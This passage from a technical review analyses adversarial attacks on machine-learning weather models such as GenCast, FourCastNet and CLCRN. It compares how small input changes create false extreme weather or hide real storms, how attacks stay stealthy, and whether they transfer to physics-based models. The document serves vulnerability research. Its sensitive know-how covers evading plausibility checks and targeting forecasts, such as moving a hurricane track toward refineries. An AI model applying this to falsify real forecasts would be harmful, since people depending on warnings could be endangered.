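When calculating gradients, Imgrund and colleagues replace the 40 passes of the process with two, one from its noisier half and one from its cleaner half, so a two-day forecast needs 8 passes instead of 160. They draw new noise each time they update the input change, which favours changes that work for many draws. The resulting gradient is rough but good enough to guide the search.

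The attack requires little computation. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran it with a 12-hour forecast and needed about 14 seconds per weather event.

### What the percentage measures

The attack by Imgrund and colleagues can alter every value in both of GenCast's input states, more than 10 million in all, by a small amount each. In their abstract, they write that it changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, which sounds like an attack on only about 5,000 of the more than 5 million values in one global state on GenCast's 1-degree grid.

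Imgrund and colleagues let the attacker increase the noise in the analysis by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation, which they chose as a cautious estimate of what control of one satellite would allow. The background error is the typical difference between a short forecast and the analysis that follows it. They use it to estimate the size of the errors that every analysis already contains, and calculated it by running GenCast for one 12-hour step and comparing the result with ERA5.

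The changes themselves can be larger than 0.25% of the background error. In slides for a talk on the attack, Imgrund and colleagues treat the natural noise and the attacker's changes as independent, so their variances add. If the background error has standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and the attacker raises the total by a share $p$, the attacker's changes have a standard deviation of

$$\varepsilon=\sigma_b\sqrt{(1+p)^2-1}\approx\sigma_b\sqrt{2p}$$

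For $p$ = 0.25%, this is about 7% of the background error. The paper could also be read as limiting the changes themselves to 0.25%, but 7% is more likely because Ueyama and colleagues used a budget of 0.07 "in normalized units", which they took from the original code.

If the background error in surface temperature were 1 °C, for example, the attacker could change temperatures by about 0.07 °C. That is much less than the random temperature errors of about 2 °C that FourCastNetv2's forecast of Hurricane Florence withstood, although that is a different model. The attacker's changes have a large effect because the search finds changes whose effects add up, while the effects of random errors mostly cancel out.

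The limit is also a global average, so it doesn't account for differences between regions. Background errors are usually smaller where there are many instruments, so a change of the permitted size could be easier to detect over Europe than over the Southern Ocean.

### Inventing extreme weather

For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres. For each place they picked a random time in 2022 and altered the ERA5 states from two days before that time. They ran separate attacks to raise wind speed, temperature and 12-hour rainfall. They measured success by the median shift across five ensemble members, so an attack had to move at least three of the five.

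A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the climatology by more than a fixed threshold. This threshold was the 99th percentile of each grid point's yearly maximum departures, averaged over the globe. At a typical place, a departure this large happens about once a century. Using the same definition for rain, Ueyama and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 67 millimetres in 12 hours and found only 219 cases above it worldwide in 2022.

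The table gives the average results. The middle column follows from the formula above.

| Increase in total noise | Size of the changes, relative to background error | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3% | More than enough for false extreme rain |
| 0.08% | 4% | About enough for false extreme wind or heat |
| 0.25% | 7% | Wind up by 30.7 m/s, temperature by 24.6 °C, rain by 221 mm |

The shifts in the last row are averages over all places and times, so some places had larger shifts. A wind increase of 30.7 metres per second, or about 111 kilometres per hour, would bring even a calm forecast close to hurricane strength. An increase of 24.6 °C would turn a freezing day in Leipzig into a summer one. The extra rain is more than three times the threshold for an extreme event.

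Some of these forecasts would look absurd to a meteorologist, but an attacker could use a smaller budget and aim for a believable one. The results for 0.05% and 0.08% suggest that producing a forecast of a rare but possible event takes much less than the maximum budget.

Places further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, but on average still less than the maximum. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that this is because the grid points are closer together near the poles. Using the same threshold everywhere may also contribute, because 67 millimetres of rain in 12 hours is less unusual in Ho Chi Minh City than in Leipzig.

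### Why earlier methods mostly failed

Imgrund and colleagues also tried two existing attacks on diffusion models, which work by removing noise. AdvDM comes from research on protecting artists' pictures from imitation by image generators, and DP-Attacker from research on robot control. Both calculate gradients from a single noise level. Within the 0.25% budget, neither attack produced forecasts of extreme wind or rain, and only DP-Attacker produced forecasts of extreme temperatures.

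Imgrund and colleagues repeated 200 of the attacks with parts of their method removed to find out which parts made the difference. The table shows the average shift in these repeats relative to the full attack.

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Simpler way of updating the input change | 89% | 93% | 54% |
| Single noise level for the gradient | 59% | 72% | 34% |
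| Both simplifications | 56% | 63% | 18% |

The better gradient matters most, especially for rain. If researchers had tested GenCast with only the two older methods, they could have concluded that no attack within this budget could make it forecast a false windstorm or flood. The full attack did so with a third of the budget or less. A better search might need even less, so the thresholds of 0.05% and 0.08% are not safe limits.

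### Hiding real extremes

An attacker might also want to hide a dangerous event that the model would otherwise forecast correctly. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on three past events, using the full 0.25% budget to alter the data two and a half days before each peak.

Cyclone Amphan brought floods to Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka in May 2020. GenCast's original forecast correctly showed the storm strengthening and heavy rain on land. After the attack, the forecast showed no rain anywhere in the target region. The intermediate forecast states looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached the coast.

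For the European heatwave of 2006, Imgrund and colleagues targeted only the eastern part of the hot area, but the heat also disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas. The search pushed the temperature as low as it could, so the forecast showed only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which would make a forecaster suspicious. They suggest that an attacker could avoid this overshoot by choosing a target temperature.

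For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, an attack on GenCast reduced the forecast wind at the actual landfall site near New Orleans and raised it at another place. The forecast storm moved to the new site, and its centre of low pressure moved too, although the search targeted only wind. GenCast has learned how wind and pressure go together, so it produced a consistent false storm without the attacker having to design one.

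These three cases show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often it would work. Ueyama and colleagues provide better evidence of how often, because they tested the GenCast attack on all 219 extreme rain events of 2022. They study weather control, the idea of weakening dangerous rain with a small physical intervention, and ran the attack as a comparison for their own method. Their version was more restricted than the original. It changed only wind and temperature, only in the later of the two starting states, and had just one 12-hour step to take effect.

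The attack still reduced the forecast rain in the target areas by 95% on average, and every grid point that had been above the extreme threshold fell below it. Another group has reproduced the main effect on a much larger set of events, although it used the same model and a method based on the original code.

Ueyama and colleagues doubt that these changes are physically realistic. The largest were high in the atmosphere, while heavy rain forms mostly in its lower and middle layers. In the Indian and Mozambican examples, the rain vanished without any increase nearby. Their own method steers GenCast's noise removal instead of adding changes to a finished state. It reduced the rain by 31 to 85%, depending on the strength of the steering, and moved some of it to neighbouring areas. It also disturbed the forecast for the rest of the world about 5 to 17 times less than the added changes did.

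The disappearance of the rain in the 2026 test was less plausible than the decay of Amphan. This may be because Amphan had two and a half days to lose its rain over the sea in the false forecast, while the storms in the 2026 test had 12 hours.

### WAAPO and the size of a stealthy change

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked FourCastNet, an early learned model from NVIDIA and partners. FourCastNet always gives the same forecast for the same input, so software can differentiate it directly. Its input is a single state of 20 variables on a 0.25-degree grid, or about 21 million values.

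The attack, called WAAPO, tries to make a forecast match a complete map chosen in advance. In the experiments, the attacker wanted the 24-hour forecast to look like the weather of five days ahead. WAAPO minimises

$$\|f(x+\delta)-y^*\|^2+P_{\text{max}}+P_{\text{rough}}$$

where $y^*$ is the target map. The penalty $P_{\text{max}}$ grows if any variable exceeds the highest value in an ordinary five-day forecast, and $P_{\text{rough}}$ grows if the maps become too uneven. The attacker can also confine the changes to certain variables and to a chosen region.

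Arif and colleagues tried three versions of their attack on FourCastNet. With no constraints, the altered 24-hour temperature forecast was closer to the five-day target than to the true temperatures at 24 hours. The result was similar when they changed only the temperature two metres above the ground. When they also confined the changes to a rectangle around South America, the forecast changed mostly there but did not match the target. They suggest that FourCastNet mixes information between regions, which dilutes a local change. Without the roughness penalty, the changes in the rectangle formed a clearly visible patch.

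Arif and colleagues provide weak evidence about how precisely an attacker could control a forecast. They show the match in maps but do not quantify it, and they describe only one starting date, at the beginning of 2018.

WAAPO also sets no limit on the total size of the change. Arif and colleagues measured this size afterwards and compared it with random noise of 0.3 standard deviations in every variable, which hardly affects FourCastNet's average forecast. The temperature-only change was 56.5% as large as this noise, and the South American change was 10.5% as large. They conclude that changes smaller than harmless noise can greatly alter the forecast.

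The comparison makes the changes look smaller than they are. The noise covers all 20 variables over the whole globe, while WAAPO puts its entire change into one variable. If the ratios follow the formula in the paper, the typical change to each altered temperature is

$$0.565\times 0.3\times\sqrt{20}\approx 0.76$$

standard deviations, or about 15 °C. In the South American case, WAAPO altered 60,000 of the 21 million values. The same calculation gives 0.59 standard deviations, or about 12 °C. Errors of that size would be obvious to anyone who compared the altered map with the previous forecast, however smooth they looked.

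The changes to the inputs are also larger than most of the differences the attack was trying to create, because temperatures in most of the world rarely change by 15 °C over four days. The changes may be this large because much of what was added had no effect on the forecast, like the fine-grained noise that can build up in searches such as Vonich and Hakim's. WAAPO has no penalty on size that would remove it. A different search might therefore produce the same forecast with a smaller change.

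### FABLE and natural-looking inputs

In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) focused on making the altered input look natural. Most of their tests used CLCRN, a small network that they trained on daily weather at 1,320 grid points across North America. It forecasts either temperature or rain for the next 12 days from the previous 12. They also attacked a version of FourCastNet that they had adapted to forecast one variable for three days on a coarse global grid of 2,048 points.

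In the North American tests, the attacker targeted one of ten large American cities. For temperature, the attacker tried to raise a low forecast or lower a high one by 9 to 10 °C, with smaller shifts on the days before and after. A change of 9 to 10 °C is about three times CLCRN's normal temperature error of about 3.4 °C. For rain, the attacker tried to turn an ordinary forecast into an extreme one, or the reverse.

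FABLE uses wavelets, which separate the broad pattern in a set of data from the fine detail. In the simplest case, the Haar wavelet, two neighbouring values $x_1$ and $x_2$ become

$$L=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad H=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Here $L$ holds the average of two neighbouring values and $H$ their difference. If two neighbouring points have temperatures of 20 and 22 °C, changing only $H$ could make them 19.9 and 22.1 °C, which keeps their average at 21 °C. FABLE separates the data in this way from north to south, from east to west and in time, giving eight components that range from the smoothest to the most detailed. It leaves the smoothest component unchanged and allows the largest changes in the most detailed one.

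As a result, the average over any block of two by two grid points and two days stays the same. A weather service that checked only such averages would not detect the change. But data assimilation also combines neighbouring measurements, so it could remove much of the alternating pattern before it reached an analysis-based model. What counts as "fine detail" depends on the grid. On the coarse global grid, neighbouring points are over 600 kilometres apart at the equator, so the most detailed component includes patterns as large as a storm.

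### How FABLE measures success

Deng and colleagues score an attack in three ways. Closeness is the size of the input change. Accuracy has two parts, the total difference from the false forecast at the target and the total unwanted change everywhere else. To judge natural appearance, they check whether values at neighbouring places and times are still as closely related as before. For places they use Moran's I,

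$$I=\frac{n}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i-\bar x)(x_j-\bar x)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of locations, $\bar x$ their average value, $w_{ij}$ a weight that falls with the distance between two locations, and $W$ the sum of the weights. The value is high if nearby locations tend to be warm or cold together and near zero if the map is random. For times they use the correlation between each location's record and the same record some steps later. The score is the difference between the altered and the original input, so zero is best.

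The table compares FABLE with ALA, a gradient-based attack designed for renewable-energy forecasts, and with a search that tries many random perturbations and keeps the best. Values are either in units of each variable's standard deviation or differences in correlation, and lower is better.

| Test and method | Error at target | Error elsewhere | Input change | Difference in spatial pattern | Difference in temporal pattern |
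|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N. American temperature, FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| N. American temperature, ALA | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.015 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| N. American temperature, random | 2.22 | 288 | 0.062 | 0.121 | 0.154 |
| N. American rain, FABLE | 69.4 | 61 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| N. American rain, ALA | 63.0 | 147 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| N. American rain, random | 69.0 | 5,143 | 0.927 | 0.348 | 0.164 |
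| Global temperature, FABLE | 3.05 | 22 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.029 |
| Global temperature, ALA | 0.63 | 14 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.074 |
| Global temperature, random | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.171 | 0.044 | 0.225 |

For temperature, both gradient-based attacks came far closer to the false forecast than random search did. FABLE changed each value in the global temperature input by an average of about 0.2 °C. These averages come from 4,800 attacks for each North American variable and 3,000 for each global one, so they are much more reliable than a few chosen examples.

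For rain, FABLE's inputs look natural, but the attack ended up no closer to the target than random search, and ALA reduced the remaining error by only 9%. Rainfall is zero or near zero on most days and occasionally very high, so moving a forecast from one extreme to the other takes a large change.

Deng and colleagues rank FABLE first because it came first in 11 of 20 comparisons, against five for ALA. This count gives every measure equal weight and obscures that FABLE never had the lowest error at the target. ALA also disturbed other places less than FABLE did in the global temperature test. FABLE's consistent advantage is that it changes the input less.

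An attacker can trade accuracy for stealth by changing how strongly FABLE penalises input changes. In one series of tests on North American temperature, making the penalty 100 times stronger reduced the average input change from 0.0135 to 0.0006, while the error at the target rose only from 0.39 to 0.57. Making the original penalty 1,000 times stronger raised the error to 2.05, about as bad as random search. The input changes in the main results were therefore considerably larger than a temperature attack on CLCRN requires.

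The two measures of natural appearance cannot detect every suspicious input. Both subtract the average first, so adding 5 °C to every temperature would leave them at zero. They also apply to only one variable at a time, so in a full weather model they could miss an altered wind field that has a normal spatial pattern but contradicts the pressure field. Deng and colleagues identify consistency between variables as a problem for future work.

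### Moving a cyclone's forecast track

Several of the same researchers then attacked predicted tropical cyclone paths, which forecasters use directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) used TempestExtremes, a program that finds cyclones in forecast maps, with ten-day forecasts from GraphCast. In one example, they moved the forecast path of Hurricane Maria to a region with many oil refineries.

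TempestExtremes applies fixed rules, such as a minimum wind speed, and outputs yes or no at each point. A small change in the wind usually leaves the output the same, so there is no useful gradient. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the program and took gradients from the network instead. Fewer than one location in 10,000 contains a cyclone at any time, so a network that never detected one would be right almost everywhere. To prevent this, they trained the network to recognise the area around each storm as well as its centre.

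Cyc-Attack first alters GraphCast's finished forecast so that the tracking program TempestExtremes finds a false path. An attacker who stopped there would need access to the forecast files but would not have to falsify any observations. The method then uses the altered forecast as a guide to find a change in GraphCast's input that leads to the same path. Only this second step involves falsified observations, and it is harder because the effect of the change has to persist through the whole forecast.

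### Comparing the attacks

The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and CLCRN differ in almost every part of their design.

| | GenCast attack | WAAPO | FABLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the input | Over 10 million | About 21 million | 15,840 (North America) or 24,576 (global) |
| Forecast length | 2 to 2.5 days | 1 day | 12 or 3 days |
| Target | The highest or lowest possible value in a small area, or a moved storm | A complete map from another day | A chosen value at a city or a small group of grid points |
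| Limit on the change | A standard deviation for each variable | None on total size | 2.5 standard deviations for each value, plus a penalty |
| Typical size of the change | Up to about 7% of the background error | About 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations where applied | About 0.01 standard deviations for temperature |
| Check on realism | Size compared with normal error | Smoothness and maximum values | Correlation in space and time |

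The budgets use different units. The standard deviation of surface temperature, about 20 °C worldwide, is many times larger than a typical background error. The GenCast attack probably changed temperatures by less than 0.1 °C, FABLE by a few tenths of a degree and WAAPO by more than 10 °C. FABLE's limit of 2.5 standard deviations would allow changes of over 50 °C in the global test, so only the penalty kept the actual changes small.

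The tests would not be equal even with the same limit on changes to each value. GenCast's input has over 600 times as many values as CLCRN's, which allows an attacker about 25 times as much total change. GenCast also takes in wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, so an attacker can alter them together to create a false storm. An attacker on CLCRN can alter only past temperatures at 1,320 points, which leaves far fewer ways to change the forecast.

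The targets also differ in difficulty. Imgrund and colleagues mostly tried to shift a value as far as possible, so any large shift in the right direction counted as success. Success with WAAPO and FABLE required reaching a set value or map, and an attack could miss by overshooting. A shift of 24.6 °C in GenCast and a missed target map in FourCastNet therefore do not show that GenCast is more vulnerable.

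To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to attack each one from the same dates, with the same aim, forecast length and limit relative to normal analysis error. They would also need a search suited to each model, since the two older methods made GenCast look much safer than it was. Ueyama and colleagues ran two methods on the same GenCast forecasts, but only one had a fixed budget.

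## Whether attacks exploit model flaws or real atmospheric instability

Imgrund and colleagues made GenCast forecast false heatwaves with temperature changes that were probably smaller than 0.1 °C. One possible explanation is that GenCast learned to respond to patterns that would hardly affect the real atmosphere. The other is that the atmosphere itself was unstable. On some days a tiny difference in the right place does change the weather a few days later, and an accurate model has to reproduce this. Both can contribute to the same false forecast.

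The remedy depends on whether the sensitivity comes from the model or the atmosphere. If it comes from the model, developers can try to remove it by changing the network or its training. A physics-based forecast from the same altered analysis would stay roughly correct, so forecasters could notice that the two forecasts disagree. If the atmosphere itself is unstable, retraining can't remove the sensitivity, and the physics-based forecast would go wrong in much the same way. Weather services would then have to protect the measurements in the sensitive area or add more of them.

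### What a transfer test measures

In a transfer test, researchers compute a perturbation on one model and add it to the starting state of another. If the perturbation exploits a flaw that only the first model has, most of its effect should disappear. If it exploits a real atmospheric instability, the effect should persist in any model that represents the atmosphere well, including a physics-based one.

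For small changes, a single number describes the result. Let $g$ be the attacker's aim, $A$ the learned model's response to small input changes and $M$ the physics-based model's response. The most effective perturbation for the learned model points in the direction $A^Tg$. In the physics-based model, it achieves a share

$$c=\frac{(A^Tg)\cdot(M^Tg)}{\|A^Tg\|\,\|M^Tg\|}$$

of the largest effect that any perturbation of the same size could have there. This share, the cosine similarity, is 1 if both models are sensitive to the same pattern and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

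In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on the same 50 simulations of a simple fluid, heated from below and cooled from above, and tested them on 20 others. For each network, they calculated how the temperature in a small target area depended on earlier temperatures and velocities, and compared this with the dependence given by the adjoint of the equations behind the simulations.

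| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO (the type used in FourCastNet) | 3 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 |

All four networks forecast the fluid well, with average errors below about 12% after 100 steps. But the second-best forecaster's sensitivities were no more accurate than the worst forecaster's. The true sensitivity formed a continuous band upstream of the target, while the Swin Transformer's formed disconnected patches with exaggerated values near the target. Good forecast scores are therefore weak evidence that a model responds correctly to small changes.

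The similarities also show why random noise is an easy comparison to beat. The fluid's state has about 25,000 numbers, so a random perturbation would typically have a similarity of 0.01 or less. A perturbation computed on one of the two worst networks would miss 70% of the possible effect in the true equations but still have some 30 times the effect of random noise. If a perturbation beats noise in a second model, some of the sensitivity is real, but much of it may still be false.

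The choice of second model matters as well. Adversarial changes can sometimes fool several networks, as Vonich and Hakim point out in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2026). Most learned weather models train on ERA5, so they could share a sensitivity that the real atmosphere lacks. Transfer to a physics-based model is stronger evidence of real instability because its equations don't come from ERA5.

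### Moving typhoons in FuXi and WRF

Pu and colleagues ran a transfer test of this stronger kind on 12 tropical cyclones over the western North Pacific from 2020 to 2023, none of them in FuXi's training data. For each storm, they used FuXi to compute a conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation (CNOP), the change within a given size limit that most alters the forecast. The target area was a 10-by-10-degree box around the storm's predicted position after five days. They then added the same perturbation to the starting state of WRF, a widely used physics-based regional model, run on a 15-kilometre grid.

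The perturbation could alter only wind and temperature, from roughly 800 metres above sea level upwards, in a region from the equator to 60 degrees north and from 100 to 180 degrees east. Pu and colleagues left out humidity because learned models still have difficulty with moist processes. They limited the perturbation's average energy to 0.4 m²/s², about the size of normal analysis error. Spread evenly, this corresponds to changes of around 0.5 metres per second in each wind component and 0.3 °C in temperature.

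They also removed patterns smaller than 2 degrees, or about 200 kilometres, from the gradient at every step of the search. A model can represent weather realistically only down to about seven times its grid spacing. FuXi's grid spacing is about 25 kilometres, so its limit is about 175 kilometres. The filter therefore stopped the search from building up fine patterns that FuXi might respond to for no physical reason.

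The main example is Typhoon Chanthu of September 2021. Without a perturbation, both FuXi and WRF forecast its track to within 100 kilometres for five days. With the CNOP, the forecast storm moved west towards southern China instead of turning north. After five days, it was more than 1,400 kilometres from its position in the original forecast in both models.

Meteorologists can explain this shift. The perturbation strengthened the edge of the high-pressure area near the storm and weakened a trough of low pressure over western China, which would have helped draw the storm north. When Pu and colleagues split the perturbation into parts, the part furthest from Chanthu moved the track most. For another storm, Chan-hom, the part around the storm's core had the largest effect. For all three storms they examined this way, the whole perturbation had a much larger effect than any single part.

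For all 12 storms and in both models, the CNOP changed the forecast in the target area more than random noise of the same size. It also had a larger effect than a mixture of CNOP and noise, and than perturbations made from the errors of 36-hour FuXi forecasts. The forecast errors are the fairest comparison because they have the spatial patterns of real weather. But the best evidence for real instability is that Chanthu's perturbation had nearly as large an effect in WRF as in FuXi. If a false sensitivity in FuXi had caused most of the shift, the effect in WRF should have been far smaller.

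Pu and colleagues did not compute WRF's own CNOPs, so their results do not show how close FuXi's perturbations come to the worst case in WRF. They also chose long-lived storms that both models forecast fairly well. The models may agree less about short-lived storms, or about heavy rain, where humidity matters more.

### Improving GraphCast and Pangu-Weather

Vonich and Hakim searched for changes to GraphCast's starting states that would improve its forecasts. They took two starting times for every day of 2020, 732 in all, and adjusted each starting state to bring the following 14 days of forecasts as close as possible to ERA5. In every case, this cut the squared error at ten days by between 77% and 91%, with an average of 86%, so the typical error fell by a little over 60%.

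They then gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather. The average reduction in its error peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's was 62%, so about a third of the improvement transferred. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse.

Part of the loss has practical causes. Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting states and has no input for vertical wind or rainfall. Vonich and Hakim also had to interpolate the changes from a 1-degree grid to a 0.25-degree grid. But they conclude that the adjusted states also compensated for errors specific to GraphCast.

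Their earlier study, published in 2024, found similar ten-day improvements in both models for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which suggested that GraphCast's own errors were unimportant. The result was very different with 732 starting times, so a successful transfer for one storm or heatwave is weak evidence about others.

In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim tried to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model. They first confirmed that one cannot tell from a better forecast which of the two a search has corrected. Over 36 dates in 2017, GraphCast's error fell by 79% when they adjusted only the starting state and by 76% when they adjusted only a small set of corrections to the model's weights.

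They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. At each step, the search generated a change to the starting state and a change to GraphCast's weights. It kept the change to the starting state only if both models' forecasts improved. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the search changed the weights instead. The table shows how much the resulting starting states alone reduced the error for the 500-hectopascal surface, averaged over ten days.

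| Changes to the starting state that the search kept | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| All that improved GraphCast | 79% | 14% |
| Only those that improved both models | 31% | 21% |

The gap between the models narrowed from 64 to 10 percentage points (the figures in the table are rounded), mostly because GraphCast improved less, though Pangu-Weather's improvement also grew by half. GraphCast's forecasts did not have to get worse, since its error fell by 75% with the changed weights as well.

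This is good evidence that an unrestricted search puts a lot of model-specific correction into the starting state. It is weaker evidence that the remaining changes bring the state closer to the truth, because the referee check can miss errors that both models share. Part of the benefit may also come from stopping the search in time. On half of the dates, if Vonich and Hakim had stopped the unrestricted search at the best moment, it would have improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts more than the refereed search did.

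An attacker could use the same method and keep only changes that mislead several models at once. Such an attack would depend less on the flaws of any one model, so a second learned model would be a less reliable check.

### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The typhoon perturbations transferred almost completely and the GraphCast improvements transferred poorly, mainly because the two searches had different targets. For example, if GraphCast's forecast for Paris is 3 °C too warm, an error in the starting state might cause 1 °C of the error and the model's own warm drift the other 2 °C. The search would find a starting state that cools the forecast by 3 °C. If Pangu-Weather has no such drift, its original forecast would be only 1 °C too warm, and the new starting state would make it 2 °C too cold. The improvement would fail to transfer even though both models respond to the change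 in the same way.

Pu and colleagues compared each model's perturbed forecast with its original forecast, so any drift mostly cancels out and their test measures whether two models respond alike. Vonich and Hakim's test also depends on whether the models make the same errors, so the weak transfer they found is not good evidence that GraphCast has a false sensitivity. Comparing sensitivities directly, as Chen and colleagues did for the heated fluid, is a better way to test for false sensitivity.

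The length of the forecast also matters, because a model's own errors build up over time. A search over 14 days therefore has more errors to compensate for than a search over five. In the experiment with the referee, 17% of the proposed steps improved both models while the search covered five days, but only 10% did once it covered ten. For the typhoons, longer forecasts made the perturbations broader. A one-day CNOP was concentrated near Chanthu's centre, and its effect on the track faded after about two days. The five-day CNOP reached from the western Pacific to western China.

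Requiring changes to be smooth helps distinguish real instability from model flaws, but it is not enough, because a smooth, large-scale change can compensate for a model's drift as well as a noisy one can. Pu and colleagues filtered out small patterns completely, while Vonich and Hakim's first study allowed them. Vonich and Hakim's November study penalised small-scale noise, yet without the referee, Pangu-Weather's error still fell by only 14%.

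Both groups used changes about as large as normal analysis errors, so size does not explain why their results differ. Vonich and Hakim, for instance, typically changed the temperature about 1.5 kilometres up by 0.3 °C. The attacker's changes to GenCast's inputs were much smaller, only about 7% of the background error, which limits what either group's result shows about GenCast. Energy depends on the square of the size, so these smaller changes have about 0.5% of the energy of a normal error, or roughly 0.002 m²/s² on the scale Pu and colleagues used.

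Their smallest mapped perturbation of Chanthu, at 0.1 m²/s², moved the storm by less than 400 kilometres. If the shift is proportional to the perturbation's amplitude, which scales as the square root of that value, a perturbation of 0.002 m²/s² would move the storm by less than 60 kilometres, well within FuXi's average five-day error of 272 kilometres. An attacker who concentrated the whole global budget around one storm could move it further. Even so, the estimate suggests that real instability might not fully explain the largest shifts in GenCast. The estimate is rough because it uses one typhoon and a different model.

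Causing an error is also easier than removing one. A forecast can be wrong in many ways, but Vonich and Hakim needed theirs to match 56 consecutive states of the real atmosphere. They argue that their search is less likely to exploit quirks of the network because it reduces error instead of increasing it. This argument is weak on its own, since the attack by Arif and colleagues also minimises a difference, in their case between the forecast and a false map.

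The real atmosphere followed Vonich and Hakim's target, so at least one physically possible starting state leads there. Their average change to the starting state also makes physical sense, because it strengthens the tropical overturning circulation, which ERA5 appears to underestimate when compared with independent measurements. But an attacker may choose a forecast that no possible starting state leads to. Deng and colleagues sometimes failed to make GraphCast forecast the false cyclone track they wanted, and they suggest that there may be no permitted change to its input that would produce it.

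### Guided changes to rainfall

Ueyama and colleagues tried to find perturbations that could plausibly occur in the atmosphere. At every stage of GenCast's noise removal except the last, their method estimates how the current state affects later rain in the target area and adjusts the state slightly to reduce that rain. The following stages then bring the state back towards the kinds of weather in the training data. The perturbation is the difference between the final state and the one GenCast produces without these adjustments.

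To check whether the changes depended on GenCast, they ran GraphCast with the same changes and with those from their restricted version of the GenCast attack. The table gives the average reduction in 12-hour rainfall in the target areas.

| Method | In GenCast | In GraphCast | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95% | 48% | 50% |
| Guided, weakest setting | 31% | 15% | 48% |
| Guided, middle setting | 72% | 43% | 60% |
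| Guided, strongest setting | 85% | 56% | 66% |

About half of the attack's effect survived in GraphCast, so the effect was not entirely specific to GenCast. At the strongest setting, the guided changes were smaller than the attack's but reduced GraphCast's forecast rain more, which supports the idea that the guided changes contain less model-specific structure. At the weakest setting, however, they transferred no better than the attack.

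Outside the target areas, the attack's effects were much more specific to GenCast, where the typical disturbance to rainfall was almost nine times larger than in GraphCast. In GraphCast, the attack disturbed the rest of the world about as much as the strongest guided changes did.

Ueyama and colleagues also judged plausibility by how far each perturbation moved GenCast's internal representation away from the one for real weather. The guided changes also did better on this measure, but the measure is partly circular. If GenCast has learned a false relation between wind and rain, a guided change can exploit it and still produce a normal internal representation. GraphCast provides a more independent check, but it comes from the same laboratory and was also trained on ERA5.

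### The missing test with a physics-based model

Nobody appears to have published a test that runs a physics-based model on the perturbations from the GenCast attack, WAAPO or FABLE. Ueyama and colleagues call this a more rigorous test and leave it to future work. They warn that physics-based models need wind, pressure and temperature to be in balance at the start, and that unbalanced changes may quickly decay.

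A perturbation could decay in the physics-based model for two reasons. If the attacker's original change was unbalanced, the real atmosphere would disperse it too, so the model's weak response is realistic. If the researchers upset the balance by interpolating the change to a new grid, the weak response is an artefact. They could test for this by converting the perturbation to the new grid and back, then checking whether it still misleads GenCast. Changes to the height of pressure surfaces need particular care. Vonich and Hakim cite evidence that learned models are especially sensitive to them from *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, a study of the European storm Xynthia by Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025).

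A full test could reuse the 100 places and dates from the GenCast attack. The test would run GenCast and a global physics-based model from the same ERA5 state, with and without the perturbation, and compare how the perturbation changes each model's forecast at the target. GenCast takes two starting states and a physics-based model takes only one, so researchers would have to confine the attack to the later state. Ueyama and colleagues have shown that attacking only the later state can work.

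A perturbation computed for a different date would be a useful control. It has the same size and texture but does not fit the day's weather, so it should have much less effect. The researchers should also find the most damaging perturbation of the same size for the physics-based model. They could use that model's adjoint, or the forward-only search by Winkler and Denhard, which works for both machine-learning and physics-based models. Without this benchmark, a weak response could mean either that the atmosphere is stable or that GenCast's perturbation has the wrong pattern.

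| GenCast's perturbation in the physics-based model | The physics-based model's own worst perturbation | Likely explanation | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect | Small effect | GenCast is too sensitive | Changing the network, comparing it with physics-based forecasts |
| Small effect | Large effect | GenCast is sensitive to the wrong patterns, but the atmosphere is unstable too | Changing the network and protecting measurements |
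| Large effect | Large effect | Real instability | Protecting or adding measurements |

In the second case, correcting GenCast could make a physically realistic attack easier, because the corrected model would respond to patterns it had previously missed.

The other two attacks are harder to test this way. In one version of WAAPO, Arif and colleagues altered only the temperature two metres above the ground. Physics-based models usually calculate this temperature from conditions at the ground and in the lowest layer of air instead of starting from it, so researchers would have to decide how to change those conditions. For FABLE, Deng and colleagues mostly attacked a network that forecasts temperature or rain from 12 days of past values of the same variable. A physics-based model starts from a single complete state of the atmosphere, so it couldn't use most of the altered history.

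## What someone who falsifies measurements can change

The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and CLCRN all changed the gridded values that go into the forecast model. Someone who tampers with a thermometer or takes over a satellite controls only measurements. For most learned models, a weather centre first combines these with millions of others, which limits how much of the grid the attacker can change and how precisely.

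### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

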